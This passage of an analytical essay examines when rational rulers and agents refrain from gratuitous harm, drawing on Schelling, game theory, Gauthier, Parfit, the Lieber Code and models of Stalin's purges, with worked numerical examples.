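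*v* > Δ*p* × *L*,

where *v* is what the cruelty is worth to him, Δ*p* is the added risk and *L* is what he stands to lose. Here the dividing line is half a percentage point. Any cost at all would put an indifferent agent off a gratuitous harm, but Caligula has to expect to lose more than 5 each time.

Danger may limit how much harm he does without preventing it altogether. Suppose that each cruelty makes his subjects more desperate, as Machiavelli warned, so that the first adds 0.1 points to the risk, the second 0.2, the third 0.3 and so on. His expected losses from the first four are then roughly 1, 2, 3 and 4. His expected loss from the fifth equals what he gains from it, so he has no reason to commit a sixth.

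The threat of losing his throne also restrains him only if he still has enough to lose. If a civil war has already reduced his 1,000 to 100, a 2-point risk is an expected loss of only 2, and he tortures the prisoner he would have spared before the war. People who want to restrain him by threatening his throne therefore have to leave him on it as long as he behaves.

The 1,000 may be the value he places on a long reign spent tormenting people, in which case he spares today's prisoner so that he can hurt many others later. While his enemies are strong, he might look much like a ruler who dislikes bloodshed. If better guards then reduce the added risk from 2 points to 0.1, he will start torturing people, although his desires have not changed. A more intelligent Caligula would judge the risk better and find more ways to reduce it, so he would make fewer reckless mistakes, but he would probably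 also be safe enough to stop holding back sooner.

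## Threats, bargaining and repeated dealings: strategic reasons for restraint since 1960

Caligula spared prisoners only when he was afraid of his subjects. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a ruler may also gain by holding back, because people will do a great deal to avoid a harm that hasn't happened yet. Others have since looked for reasons for restraint in the prospect of meeting the same people again and in the advantages of being trustworthy, although some of the same reasoning favours an agent that can't control its temper.

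### The power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes taking what one wants by force from making someone hand it over. An army strong enough to take a hill needn't care what its enemy wants unless it needs the enemy to do something. A guard who wants a prisoner to walk to jail can use a "come-along" hold, which hurts the man unless he keeps moving. The hold works only because the pain stops when he walks.

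Schelling argues that causing suffering gains nothing directly. Unless people do it for sport or revenge, they must be trying to influence somebody's behaviour, which they do by creating the expectation of more suffering. Unlike force, which succeeds when an army uses it, the power to hurt works best when the threat alone is enough. Schelling gives the example of Genghis Khan, who at first killed the peoples he defeated because he thought they could never be his friends. Later he needed captives alive so that he could drive them, including women, children and old men, ahead of his army, where they would be the first to die if anyone resisted.

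Suppose a ruler demands tribute from a town and threatens to harm it if it refuses. Paying would cost the town *C*, and the harm would cost it *H*. Since the town may suffer the harm even if it pays, it should compare the two risks. It does better to comply when

*C* < *H* × (chance of harm if it defies − chance of harm if it complies).

Suppose the harm is 100, the tribute is 40, and a town that defies the ruler has a 90 per cent chance of being harmed. If the town thinks it would still face a 10 per cent risk after paying, then paying reduces its expected harm by 100 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80, which is more than the tribute, so it pays. If it thinks the risk after paying is 60 per cent, the reduction is only 30, and it resists. Paying is worthwhile only if that risk is below 50 per cent. A ruler who destroys towns whether or not they pay makes the two chances equal, so they have no reason to pay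 him, however great the harm he threatens.

The ruler therefore has a reason not to harm people who have done what he asked. Suppose he has ten towns to tax and plunders the first one after it pays. If the other nine conclude that they face a 60 per cent risk of being plundered even if they pay, and so refuse, he loses nine payments of 40, or 360. The plunder might bring him that much, but gratuitous harm brings him nothing, so the loss of even one payment is reason enough to avoid it.

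Under this argument, he can still be savage to towns that defy him. He can even make up for a weak assurance with a worse threat. Doubling the harm to 200 raises the right-hand side from 30 to 60, so the town that expected a 60 per cent risk now pays. The argument also assumes that he has more demands to make and that other towns will hear how he treated the last one. A ruler who is collecting his final tribute, or who can kill in secret, loses nothing by harming a town that has paid.

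People whose cooperation an agent doesn't want are even worse off. Schelling distinguishes American raids on Comanche villages to make the Comanches behave, which were coercion, from exterminating them because they were in the way, which was brute force. The victims might have suffered much the same in both cases. Someone who wants only the land has no reason to assure its inhabitants that they will be spared if they comply, because he isn't offering them a choice.

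Schelling adds that coercion requires interests that are not completely opposed. If the enemy's pain were our greatest delight, he says, we would just hurt him. A Caligula who values a torture session at 5 and a town's tribute at 40 could still gain by promising to spare the town in exchange for tribute. But the town would have trouble believing him, because he will want to torture its people just as much after they have paid. A ruler who doesn't care whether they suffer can make the same promise more believably.

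### Why the strong find it hard to reassure people

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that a threat such as "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied assurance "And if you stop I won't." When the threat is meant to keep someone where he is, he can check the assurance every day, since he stays put and nobody shoots. When it is meant to make him retreat a mile, he has to wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow. Schelling thinks little can settle this in advance except the threatener's long record of keeping his word. If the target concludes that he will be attacked whatever he does, he has a reason to attack first, as Hobbes's frightened neighbours did.

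Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more believable, because it can punish defiance more easily, but makes its promises of restraint less believable, because it can also make further demands more easily after the target complies. They recommend that powerful states build a reputation for restraint by leaving alone those who have complied.

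They tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened "active measures" if the Americans refused. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that China had military superiority in the region, and the others that the United States did. They also varied whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Participants then rated on five-point scales how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and even if it gave in.

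Chinese superiority made the threat more believable by about 0.40 points and the assurance less believable by 0.18. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable by 0.34 points and had almost no effect on the threat's believability. Participants who read that China had kept its deal with Vietnam were about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

If we treat the scale points as rough probabilities, we can check these results against the condition for compliance. Power widened the gap between the two risks by about 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22 points, and a record of restraint widened it by about 0.34. Restraint should therefore have reduced resistance about 1.5 times as much as power did. On the four-point scale of willingness to resist, power lowered the average by 0.18 and restraint lowered it by 0.29, or about 1.6 times as much. The close match is probably partly luck, because the estimates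 are too imprecise to guarantee it.

The participants were ordinary citizens judging an invented crisis, and leaders might weigh the risks differently. Restraint in the story meant not asking Vietnam for more, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what a state would gain by sparing people's lives. Power helped China overall in this case, but Cebul and colleagues suggest that it could hurt a state overall when its threat is already so believable that extra strength adds little to it.

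According to Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, strong states get their way only about a third of the time when they try to coerce others. Some of these failures may occur because, as Pauly argues, targets expect punishment even if they comply. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, the United States would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the weapons it accused him of having. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya did get assurances that the Americans would not press for his removal, and he dismantled his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention against him, which probably made it harder to reassure others.

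Another explanation, from the political scientist Todd Sechser, is that weak states sometimes fight a strong one to discourage it from making further demands. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, presents a model in which threats are widely useful because they can win a state a better deal, while assurances are needed only where war would break out without them. A state that can get what it wants without reassuring anyone has less reason to build a record of restraint.

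### Meeting the same people again

A record matters only to someone who expects further dealings. Game theorists study such dealings with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a commonly used version, each gets *R* = 3 if both cooperate and *P* = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* = 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

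Now suppose that after every meeting there is a chance *δ* of another one. Each party cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Cooperating throughout is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Defecting now is worth *T* today and *P* at every later meeting, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

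With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another meeting is 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If it is 40 per cent, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

Under this formula, the threshold is much lower for gratuitous harm than for profitable harm. A gratuitous harm gains the agent nothing, so *T* is no higher than *R* and the threshold falls to (3 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0. Any chance of a future meeting is then enough to deter the harm. If the agent mildly enjoys the harm, so that *T* is 3.5, the threshold is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. If the agent would find sparing people slightly more trouble than killing them, so that *T* is 3.1, the threshold is about 0.05. Threats of retaliation should therefore be very effective against pointless cruelty, even where they are too weak to stop theft or conquest.

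But someone has to retaliate. If nobody does, the agent goes on receiving 3 at later meetings whatever it has done, so *P* equals *R*. The threshold is then 1 for any harm that benefits the agent, and since no relationship is certain to last forever, the agent goes ahead. For a gratuitous harm the fraction becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The agent neither gains nor loses by doing the harm, so it has no instrumental reason to do it or to refrain. A massacre is particularly hard to deter this way because the dead can't retaliate, so deterrence depends on survivors or onlookers.

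The formula also doesn't guarantee that two parties who could cooperate will. If each expects the other to defect every time, neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate, however often they meet. Cooperation also unravels if they know which meeting will be the last. They have no reason to cooperate at that meeting, so they can't use it to reward cooperation at the one before, and so on back to the first.

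### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells a story of Hume's about two farmers whose dealings are about to end. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once he has received help, returning it would take effort and bring him no benefit. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so each harvests alone.

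Gauthier, who had tried to answer Hobbes's Fool, proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that the farmer should become a "constrained maximiser". A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain by cheating them, provided that he does better than he would without cooperation. With anyone else, he pursues his own interest. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever benefits him most on each occasion. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what sort of person they are. The neighbour would therefore be more likely to help a constrained maximiser than a straightforward one.

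To work out when the disposition pays, let mutual defection be worth 1/3, mutual cooperation 2/3, exploiting someone 1 and being exploited 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, he misjudges the man, and loses out to him, with probability *q*. Everyone can count on 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 whenever he and a partner recognise each other, and loses 1/3 whenever someone exploits him, so he can expect

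1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he fools a constrained one, so he can expect 1/3 + 2*rq*/3. Comparing the two, being constrained pays when

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, the chance of mutual recognition must be more than three times the chance of being exploited for constraint to be the better strategy. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and straightforward maximisers fool them 20 per cent of the time, the constrained have an expected utility of about 0.43 and the straightforward 0.40. If the constrained are fooled 30 per cent of the time, they expect about 0.42 and the straightforward 0.43. If only one person in ten is constrained, recognition must be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation.

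The calculation takes the rest of the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument therefore applies only to a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, nobody can assume that half the others will choose to be constrained, and a lone constrained maximiser has nobody to cooperate with.

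Restraint is again easier to justify when the harm is pointless. An agent that resolves never to do such harm gives up nothing, unlike the farmer, who gives up a real gain when he returns his neighbour's help. If the resolution makes even one useful partner more willing to deal with the agent, the agent has a reason to adopt it and to let people see that it has.

Whether the agent then has a reason to *act* on the resolution is a separate question. Gauthier thinks so, and defends a similar claim about a puzzle that Gregory Kavka invented. A rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. He is very good at detecting intentions and pays for the intention alone, so when morning comes, drinking the toxin will gain you nothing. Gauthier says it is rational to drink it, because only someone who would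 drink it can form the intention and get the money.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. He also thinks a trustworthy person would do best to lose the disposition just long enough to break a promise secretly, then regain it. If Parfit is right, the farmer had a reason to become trustworthy but has no reason to help once his own crops are in. Whether or not Parfit is right, the neighbour gets help as long as the farmer can't change back, so the neighbour should probably worry less about the farmer's theory of rationality than about how easily the farmer can change his own character.

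### Binding oneself to carry out threats

An agent that can bind itself to keep promises can presumably also bind itself to carry out threats. Gauthier needs to rule out such threats, since people who can extort favourable terms have little reason to bargain fairly. In *Morals by Agreement* he assumed that rational people would not carry out a threat once it had failed, because doing so would leave them worse off. But returning the neighbour's help also leaves the farmer worse off, and Gauthier thought that a rational farmer would return it.

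Gauthier could say instead that everyone would be better off if nobody made threats, so rational agents would commit to neither making them nor giving in to them. Two evenly matched agents might well agree to that. But a ruler who expects to win nearly every contest of threats would lose by agreeing, and Gauthier's argument is supposed to work on people who care only about their own ends.

For some years Gauthier accepted that carrying out a failed threat could be rational, and he defended nuclear retaliation on those grounds. He changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten*. In his example, two neighbours share a lane. One proposes to stop helping with repairs, because he knows that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The other threatens to stop too if he does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lane is worth 8 to the second neighbour if both maintain it, 5 if he maintains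 it alone, and 0 if it is ruined. If his threat fails and he carries it out, he gets 0, when he could have had 5 by never making it. By contrast, the farmer who returns his neighbour's help with the harvest still ends up better off than if he had harvested alone. So Gauthier concluded that a rational person normally keeps an assurance but doesn't carry out a failed threat.

The exception is a threat that belongs to a wider policy. Gauthier describes a firm that retaliates against any competitor who cuts prices. Suppose the policy has earned the firm 20 by keeping prices up, and retaliating today would cost it 5. The firm would still be 15 better off than without the policy, so Gauthier considers retaliation rational, even if it brings no future benefit. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where the loss from carrying out the threat would exceed anything the whole policy could gain.

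Gauthier's theory can therefore require harm that serves no purpose, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hoped it would support restraint. Suppose a city has kept its empire quiet for decades by threatening to massacre rebels, then discovers that a particular massacre would deter nobody. The killing would be gratuitous, in the sense that it would not make the city any more secure. Under Gauthier's rule, the city should still carry it out, as long as the policy had done the city more good than harm. Parfit would say that the city had a reason to adopt the policy but has no reason to carry out this massacre. Gauthier himself suspects that threats might never be rational if everyone else were fully rational, because people would adopt a policy of ignoring them.

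### People with nothing to offer

A constrained maximiser cooperates only if cooperation leaves it better off than it would otherwise be, and some people can't offer that much. Suppose a town's labour is worth 10 to an agent with an army, and the empty land would be worth 12. The agent clears the town. This breaks no agreement, because the agent never had a reason to make one with the inhabitants. They would be safe if their labour were worth 13. If they grew too old to work and the land was worthless, the agent would have no reason to kill them, but it would also have no reason not to torment them.

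People's safety also depends on how well they can spot a cheat. Constrained maximisation benefits an agent only because other people detect straightforward maximisers and exclude them. An agent that can fool a group has no such reason to deal honestly with it, even if the group has plenty to offer. So the argument gives agents more reason for restraint towards clever and productive people than towards trusting and poor ones, and none towards people who aren't born yet, who can't return a favour.

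One reply is that agents would agree to protect the weak if they didn't know whether they would be weak themselves. This is a good way to think about fairness, but an agent that already knows it is strong can ask why it should honour an agreement it never made. The powerless are safer if a powerful ally of that agent cares about them and makes their protection a condition of cooperating. The agent would then have an excellent instrumental reason to leave the town alone for as long as it needs that ally.

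Gauthier could also point out that people who cooperate tend to grow fond of each other. That is true of human beings, and this fondness probably protects the weak more than any calculation about dispositions does. But it starts from dealings in which both sides gain, so it won't help someone whom others never stood to gain from dealing with.

### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger can be useful because it doesn't respond to reason, which was why Seneca thought it useless. Suppose a thief could take goods worth 20, and hunting him down would cost the owner 30, with no hope of recovering the goods. A thief who thinks the owner is calm and calculating expects him to accept the loss, but one who thinks the owner will fly into a rage and come after him whatever the expense looks for another victim.

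The owner can't get this protection just by announcing that he would pursue a thief, because anybody can say so. Frank thought real anger shows in the face and voice in ways most people find hard to fake, so others have some grounds for believing it. His theory applies to gentler feelings too. A man who would visibly be miserable if he cheated a partner is easier to trust, so a conscience can make his assurances believable.

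Suppose that an owner loses 20 each time he is robbed, and that a hot-tempered owner loses another 30 by pursuing the thief. If thieves rob a calm owner half the time, he expects to lose 0.5 × 20 = 10. If they rob a visibly hot-tempered owner 10 per cent of the time, he expects to lose 0.1 × (20 + 30) = 5. His temper is worth having, although he makes himself 30 worse off each time he acts on it. If thieves can't see his temper, they rob him half the time too, and he expects to lose 0.5 × 50 = 25. He would also be better off calm if his visible temper made him attack innocent customers and he expected to lose more than 5 as a result.

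Schelling had noticed the same advantage in people who seem ready to do something mad. He cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives. The police know what he does but leave him alone because he carries a bomb in his jacket and they believe he would set it off. The chemist explains calmly that the bomb alone wouldn't protect him, and his safety depends on what the police think of his character. Schelling also describes Nikita Khrushchev angrily telling an American visitor in 1959 that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin. Schelling allowed that such displays can work, but he didn't want the United States to rely on its enemies' guesses about a president's temper, and he thought becoming fanatical would be a large sacrifice to make for convincing threats.

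### When it is rational to be irrational

In a case that Parfit named after Schelling, a man can make himself immune to threats. A robber says that he will start killing the man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man has a drug that will make him briefly insane. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats no longer work on him and that he is in no state to call the police. Parfit thinks that he should take it.

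While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore changed the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows its effects. The beatings now achieve nothing, yet the man still had an excellent reason to take the drug that causes them.

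Parfit's other case shows how such a disposition can go wrong. Two people are stranded on an island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The second makes himself someone who always ignores threats, and since both are transparent, he can expect this to protect him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once held that it would be rational to refuse and die. Parfit thought it absurd to die over a coconut just because the disposition had been a good bet, and added that the second person would have even more reason to give in if a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Gauthier later weakened his principle to avoid this result.

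An agent deciding whether to restrain its violent impulses should start with what triggers them. A property owner with a hot temper benefits from it because thieves can avoid provoking him by leaving him alone. An impulse to hurt people even when they comply weakens every threat the agent makes, because it makes compliance as dangerous as defiance. A reputation for random cruelty might persuade people to avoid the agent, but it gives those who can't escape a reason to fight.

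Anger is also useful as a threat only if compliance can still prevent or stop it. Schelling recalls that he sometimes kept his children in order by vaguely threatening to get angry. The threat was beginning to work on one child when another pointed out that he was already angry, which left the first child with nothing to gain by behaving. Piso's soldiers were in the same position, because once he was in a rage, the missing man's return did not save any of them.

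The people being threatened must also be able to understand the threat and control themselves. Schelling compares threatening someone who can't to telling a new puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor. Two hot-tempered people can each gain by frightening calm neighbours and still destroy each other when they meet, because each relies on the other to back down.

Even where a violent temper would help, the agent may have a less harmful way to make its threats believable. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, however calm its commander is, and the enemy can see that the army can't retreat. Schelling preferred such arrangements because a government can decide in advance what will trigger them. The commander can still think clearly about everything else, including what to do with the prisoners afterwards. An agent that can commit itself this way has little use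 for rage, but someone facing a robber with no warning may have no better option than the drug that makes its taker irrational.

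## What rulers and armies gained by harming the defenceless: law, models and evidence

In April 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, which told officers how to deal with prisoners, civilians and captured towns. Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia College in New York, drafted the rules, which are usually called the Lieber Code. They turned an argument like Diodotus's into law by allowing officers to harm people only if the harm helped to win the war. Economists and political scientists have since used models and wartime records to work out how much harm would pass that test.

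### Military necessity

According to the Library of Congress's *The Lieber Code* (2018), article 14 defines military necessity as measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the law and customs of war. Under article 16, military necessity never covers cruelty, defined as "the infliction of suffering for the sake of suffering or for revenge". The article also prohibits poison, torture to extort confessions, wounding anyone outside a fight, and the wanton devastation of a district.

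An officer who cares only about winning has no reason to object to the ban on cruelty, because suffering inflicted for its own sake does not help win a war. The officer does have a reason to object to the ban on poison, because poison can kill enemy soldiers. Article 14 still excludes poison because it requires measures to be lawful as well as indispensable, but the officer would need some further reason to obey, such as the fear that the enemy will use poison too.

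Article 16 ends by excluding hostile acts that make the return to peace unnecessarily difficult. How much that forbids depends on what the army's side wants from the peace. Lincoln wanted the rebels back as fellow citizens, so his army had to take into account the hatred it caused. An army that wants the land emptied of its people can ignore that hatred.

Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) treats article 16 as a rejection of General Sherman's simple theory that war is hell. The Code still allowed an army to starve the enemy, armed or unarmed, if this brought a quicker surrender (article 17), and it let a commander refuse to take prisoners when his own survival made it impossible to keep them (article 60).

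Later treaties applied the same reasoning to weapons. In 1868, states meeting in St Petersburg agreed to give up small explosive bullets. They reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough for this, and that a weapon goes too far if it needlessly adds to disabled men's suffering. The Hague rules of 1899 banned weapons that cause "superfluous injury", and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions repeated the ban.

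Suppose two kinds of shell each disable 90 of every 100 soldiers they hit, but one also leaves fragments that surgeons can't find. The fragments add nothing to the military result, so under the test for gratuitous harm, the injury they cause is superfluous. If the fragments raised the figure to 91, the injury would no longer count as superfluous under that test.

The army itself decides what is necessary, which is a serious weakness. An officer who burns a harmless village will probably never learn that it was harmless, while one who spares a village and then loses ten men to an ambush learns of his mistake the same day. Even an honest officer who learns from experience will therefore come to overestimate how much harm he needs to do.

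### Executing a beaten rival

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *The Killing Game* models whether a ruler who has just defeated a rival for the throne should execute or spare him. If the ruler spares the rival, the rival will challenge him again. Executing the rival gives the ruler a quiet period before the next challenger appears, but also a reputation for killing people he defeats, so anyone who later defeats him may kill him too.

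A reputation for killing endangers a ruler even if nobody cares about justice. Whoever overthrows him must consider what he would do if he returned to power, and may be too frightened to let him live. Letting him live would be less of a risk if he had spared others.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the quiet period that an execution brings is worth 10 to the ruler, and living on after a defeat is worth 40. Future winners kill 80 per cent of the deposed rulers who executed a rival and 20 per cent of those who didn't. If the ruler has an even chance of losing his throne, an execution lowers his expected payoff from surviving defeat by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 12. This is more than the 10 he would gain, so he spares the rival. If better guards reduce his chance of losing to 30 per cent, the expected loss is only 7.2, so he executes the rival.

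The ruler shows mercy because he might one day need it, so the argument gives no reason for mercy to a ruler who is certain never to lose. It also weakens after the first execution, because his successors already have an 80 per cent chance of killing him and executing a second rival would not raise that chance much. And it protects only rivals, because a future winner can learn from an execution how this ruler would treat him, but learns much less from a massacre of peasants.

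Egorov and Sonin also find that rulers have a stronger incentive to kill where power is hereditary. This fits the case of Archelaus, who drowned a seven-year-old because the boy was the rightful heir.

In another model, by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for their loyalty more than their competence, and makes worse decisions as a result. Egorov and Sonin mention Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as monumental miscalculations that better-informed subordinates had no chance of preventing.

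### Killing people who might be enemies

Most rulers can't tell exactly who their enemies are. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), Gregory, Schröder and Sonin argue that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are no threat to him. An earlier version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), gives the model in full.

A share *α* of the population are enemies of the regime, and the rest are passive. If enemies make up more than a share *θ* of the population, they can overthrow the ruler, so a higher *θ* means a more secure ruler. His secret police label each person an enemy or not, and they are right with probability *ρ*, which is above one half. Among the people they label as enemies, the share who really are enemies is

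*s* = *ρα* / (*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*)).

The ruler wants to bring the enemies' share of the survivors down to *θ*. To do this he has to eliminate a share of the population equal to

*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*s* − *θ*).

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people, 100 are enemies of the ruler, who is safe as long as enemies make up no more than 8 per cent of the population. If his police never make a mistake, he kills 22 people to reach that level, all of them enemies. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, only half of the people they label as enemies really are, because there are many more harmless people to mislabel. He then kills 48 people, 24 of them harmless. If the police are right 70 per cent of the time, he knowingly kills more people than he has enemies: 159, of whom about 126 are harmless.

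The deaths of those 126 people are by-product harm. If they all survived, the ruler would be slightly safer, since there would be more passive people for each remaining enemy. The 126 die because he can't separate them from the 33 he wants dead and doesn't value their lives enough to try something else. Machiavelli's ruler was in the same position if he had only one morning to decide which of a hundred citizens to kill.

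In the model, a ruler has several reasons to hold back. If his enemies are below the threshold, he kills nobody, because each killing loses him something, such as a worker. If they are above it, he kills only until he is safe. And if his preferred policies are close enough to the voters', he does better by holding elections.

Better information reduces the number of people a ruler kills once he has chosen repression, so giving him a better police force could save many lives if he was going to kill anyway. But it also makes repression easier and therefore more attractive compared with elections, which could lead to killings by a ruler who would otherwise have risked a vote.

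Security affects this ruler differently from the one in *The Killing Game*. A ruler who is hard to overthrow has less reason to kill people who might be enemies, but also less reason to earn mercy by sparing a rival. A completely secure ruler has neither reason, so what he does will depend on his other goals.

Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that killing people could make new enemies or frighten people into obedience, but they leave out the first possibility. To add it to their example, suppose that some innocent deaths each turn one surviving relative against the regime. If the police are right 70 per cent of the time, about 21 of every 100 people killed are enemies and 79 are innocent. The enemies' share of the population rises if at least one innocent death in seven creates a new enemy. If the police are right 90 per cent of the time, the killing makes the ruler safer unless more than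 four innocent deaths in five create a new enemy.

### Stalin's quotas

Gregory and colleagues compare their model with Soviet secret police records that became available in the 1990s. In 1930-32 and 1937-38, police tribunals sentenced 715,272 people to death and sent 928,892 to camps for political offences, together about 1.5 per cent of the adult population.

The first wave targeted the kulaks, the better-off peasants, whom Stalin expected to resist giving up their land to collective farms. In January 1930 he set a limit of 60,000 people to be sent to camps or executed. By May the police had reached 65,000, of whom they executed 18,000. They also deported about 100,000 families. When some regions asked for higher limits on deportation, the leadership in Moscow refused and complained that officials were treating middling peasants as kulaks. The police sometimes checked tax documents when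 a family appealed.

In 1937 Stalin ordered a much larger operation against "former kulaks, criminals, and other anti-Soviet elements", which could mean almost anyone. The original order set limits of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences, but it invited regions to ask for higher limits. By the time Stalin stopped the operation in November 1938, the tribunals had passed 386,798 death sentences. Relatives sent the prosecutor's office 50,000 to 60,000 letters of complaint a month, with little effect. Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, told his officials it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away.

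The model attributes the difference to the quality of information. Neighbours could count a kulak's livestock, whereas a hidden enemy looked like everybody else. By 1937 the police had about 500,000 informants, but their information was not necessarily better, because many accusations came from personal grudges or torture. Stalin also believed that he had many more enemies than in 1930. Under the model, both changes should increase killing, which fits the records. Worse information should also raise the share of victims who were innocent, but having more enemies should lower it, because anyone the police pick is then more likely to be an enemy. Gregory and colleagues see clear evidence that the police convicted more innocent people in 1937-38 than in 1930-32, though no overall figures exist.

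The arrest figures fit the model less well. The police imprisoned or executed about a third of the people they arrested in 1930 and 85 per cent in 1937. The model predicts an increase, but it assumes that the police arrest people at random, that most people are not enemies, and that the police label people correctly more often than not. Under those assumptions, the police would always convict fewer than half of the people they arrest.

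Another problem for the model is Stalin's reported remark that the goal was achieved even if only 5 per cent of those killed were truly enemies. Killing with that accuracy reduces the enemies' share of the population only if they made up less than 5 per cent of it to begin with. If they made up more, killing the same number of people at random would have eliminated more enemies. He may not have meant the figure literally, but it is weak evidence that he was calculating well.

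Alongside the 1937 operation, the police targeted Poles, Germans and other nationalities whom Stalin suspected of helping foreign powers. They executed 247,175 people and imprisoned 96,556. Gregory and colleagues say the police had excellent information about these targets because internal passports recorded nationality. But a person's nationality did not show whether he was a spy, and in the Perm region only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in the operation against Germans were German.

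Much of the killing probably served the officials who carried it out. An official who released someone later "proved" to be an enemy could be shot for negligence, so it was safer to arrest too many people than too few. Interrogators needed confessions, and a confession had to name accomplices. One prisoner in Novosibirsk named five conspirators and two witnesses. If each of the five had named five more, there would have been 25 new suspects, and another round would have added 125. The police also chose some victims because they had large apartments. Stalin was responsible for these incentives, since he had created them and could end the operation with a single decree, as he eventually did, but each extra death did not necessarily make him safer.

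Others explain the terror by Stalin's character. *Scorched Earth* (Baberowski, 2012) opens with Martin Amis's remark that "Stalin did it because Stalin liked it". Stalin's refusal to let regions exceed the limits in 1930 counts against a simple version of this, since a man who just wanted as many victims as possible would have agreed. He also carried out the killings in secret, which makes more sense if he was worried about making new enemies than if he wanted to frighten people. He may still have enjoyed the killing, since a man can like killing and hold back while it is risky, as the calculating Caligula did.

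Gregory and colleagues claim only that the records are consistent with their model. An inconsistency would be hard to find with only three campaigns and three quantities that nobody measured directly. They also accept Stalin's own idea of who threatened him, though they admit that many of his victims are hard to imagine as even a future threat. The model can therefore explain why a ruler who saw enemies everywhere would kill innocent people, but it can't be used to judge whether those enemies were real.

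Rulers certainly lost something by doing such harm. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Professor Konstantin Sonin Sheds Light on Purges During Joseph Stalin's Great Terror* (2025) describes a study of the Red Army by Alexei Zakharov and Sonin. More than half of the army's high-ranking officers were arrested in 1937-38, three years before Germany invaded. A ruler who feared losing his throne in a war had good reason to keep competent generals, unless he saw the generals themselves as the greater threat.

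### Why punishing everyone may backfire

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas asks when armies kill selectively and when they punish whole communities. Selective violence targets people for what they have done, so an army needs informers, and people inform only where the army can protect them. Cederman (2020) credits Kalyvas with showing that selective violence follows from who controls the territory. An army with little control gets few names and is tempted to punish everyone in the village.

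Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence removes the reward for obedience. If the army shells a village whether or not its people help the rebels, the villagers gain no safety by refusing to help. This is the failure of assurance that Schelling warned about. Rebels can make things worse for the army by offering protection. Suppose a villager who stays at home has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the shelling, and one who joins the rebels in the hills has an 8 per cent chance of dying there. He is safer with the rebels, even if he dislikes them and doesn't want revenge.

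If the rebels are so weak that joining them carries a 20 per cent risk, he stays at home and hopes they will go away. Kalyvas accepts that indiscriminate violence can work when the rebels are too weak to protect anyone.

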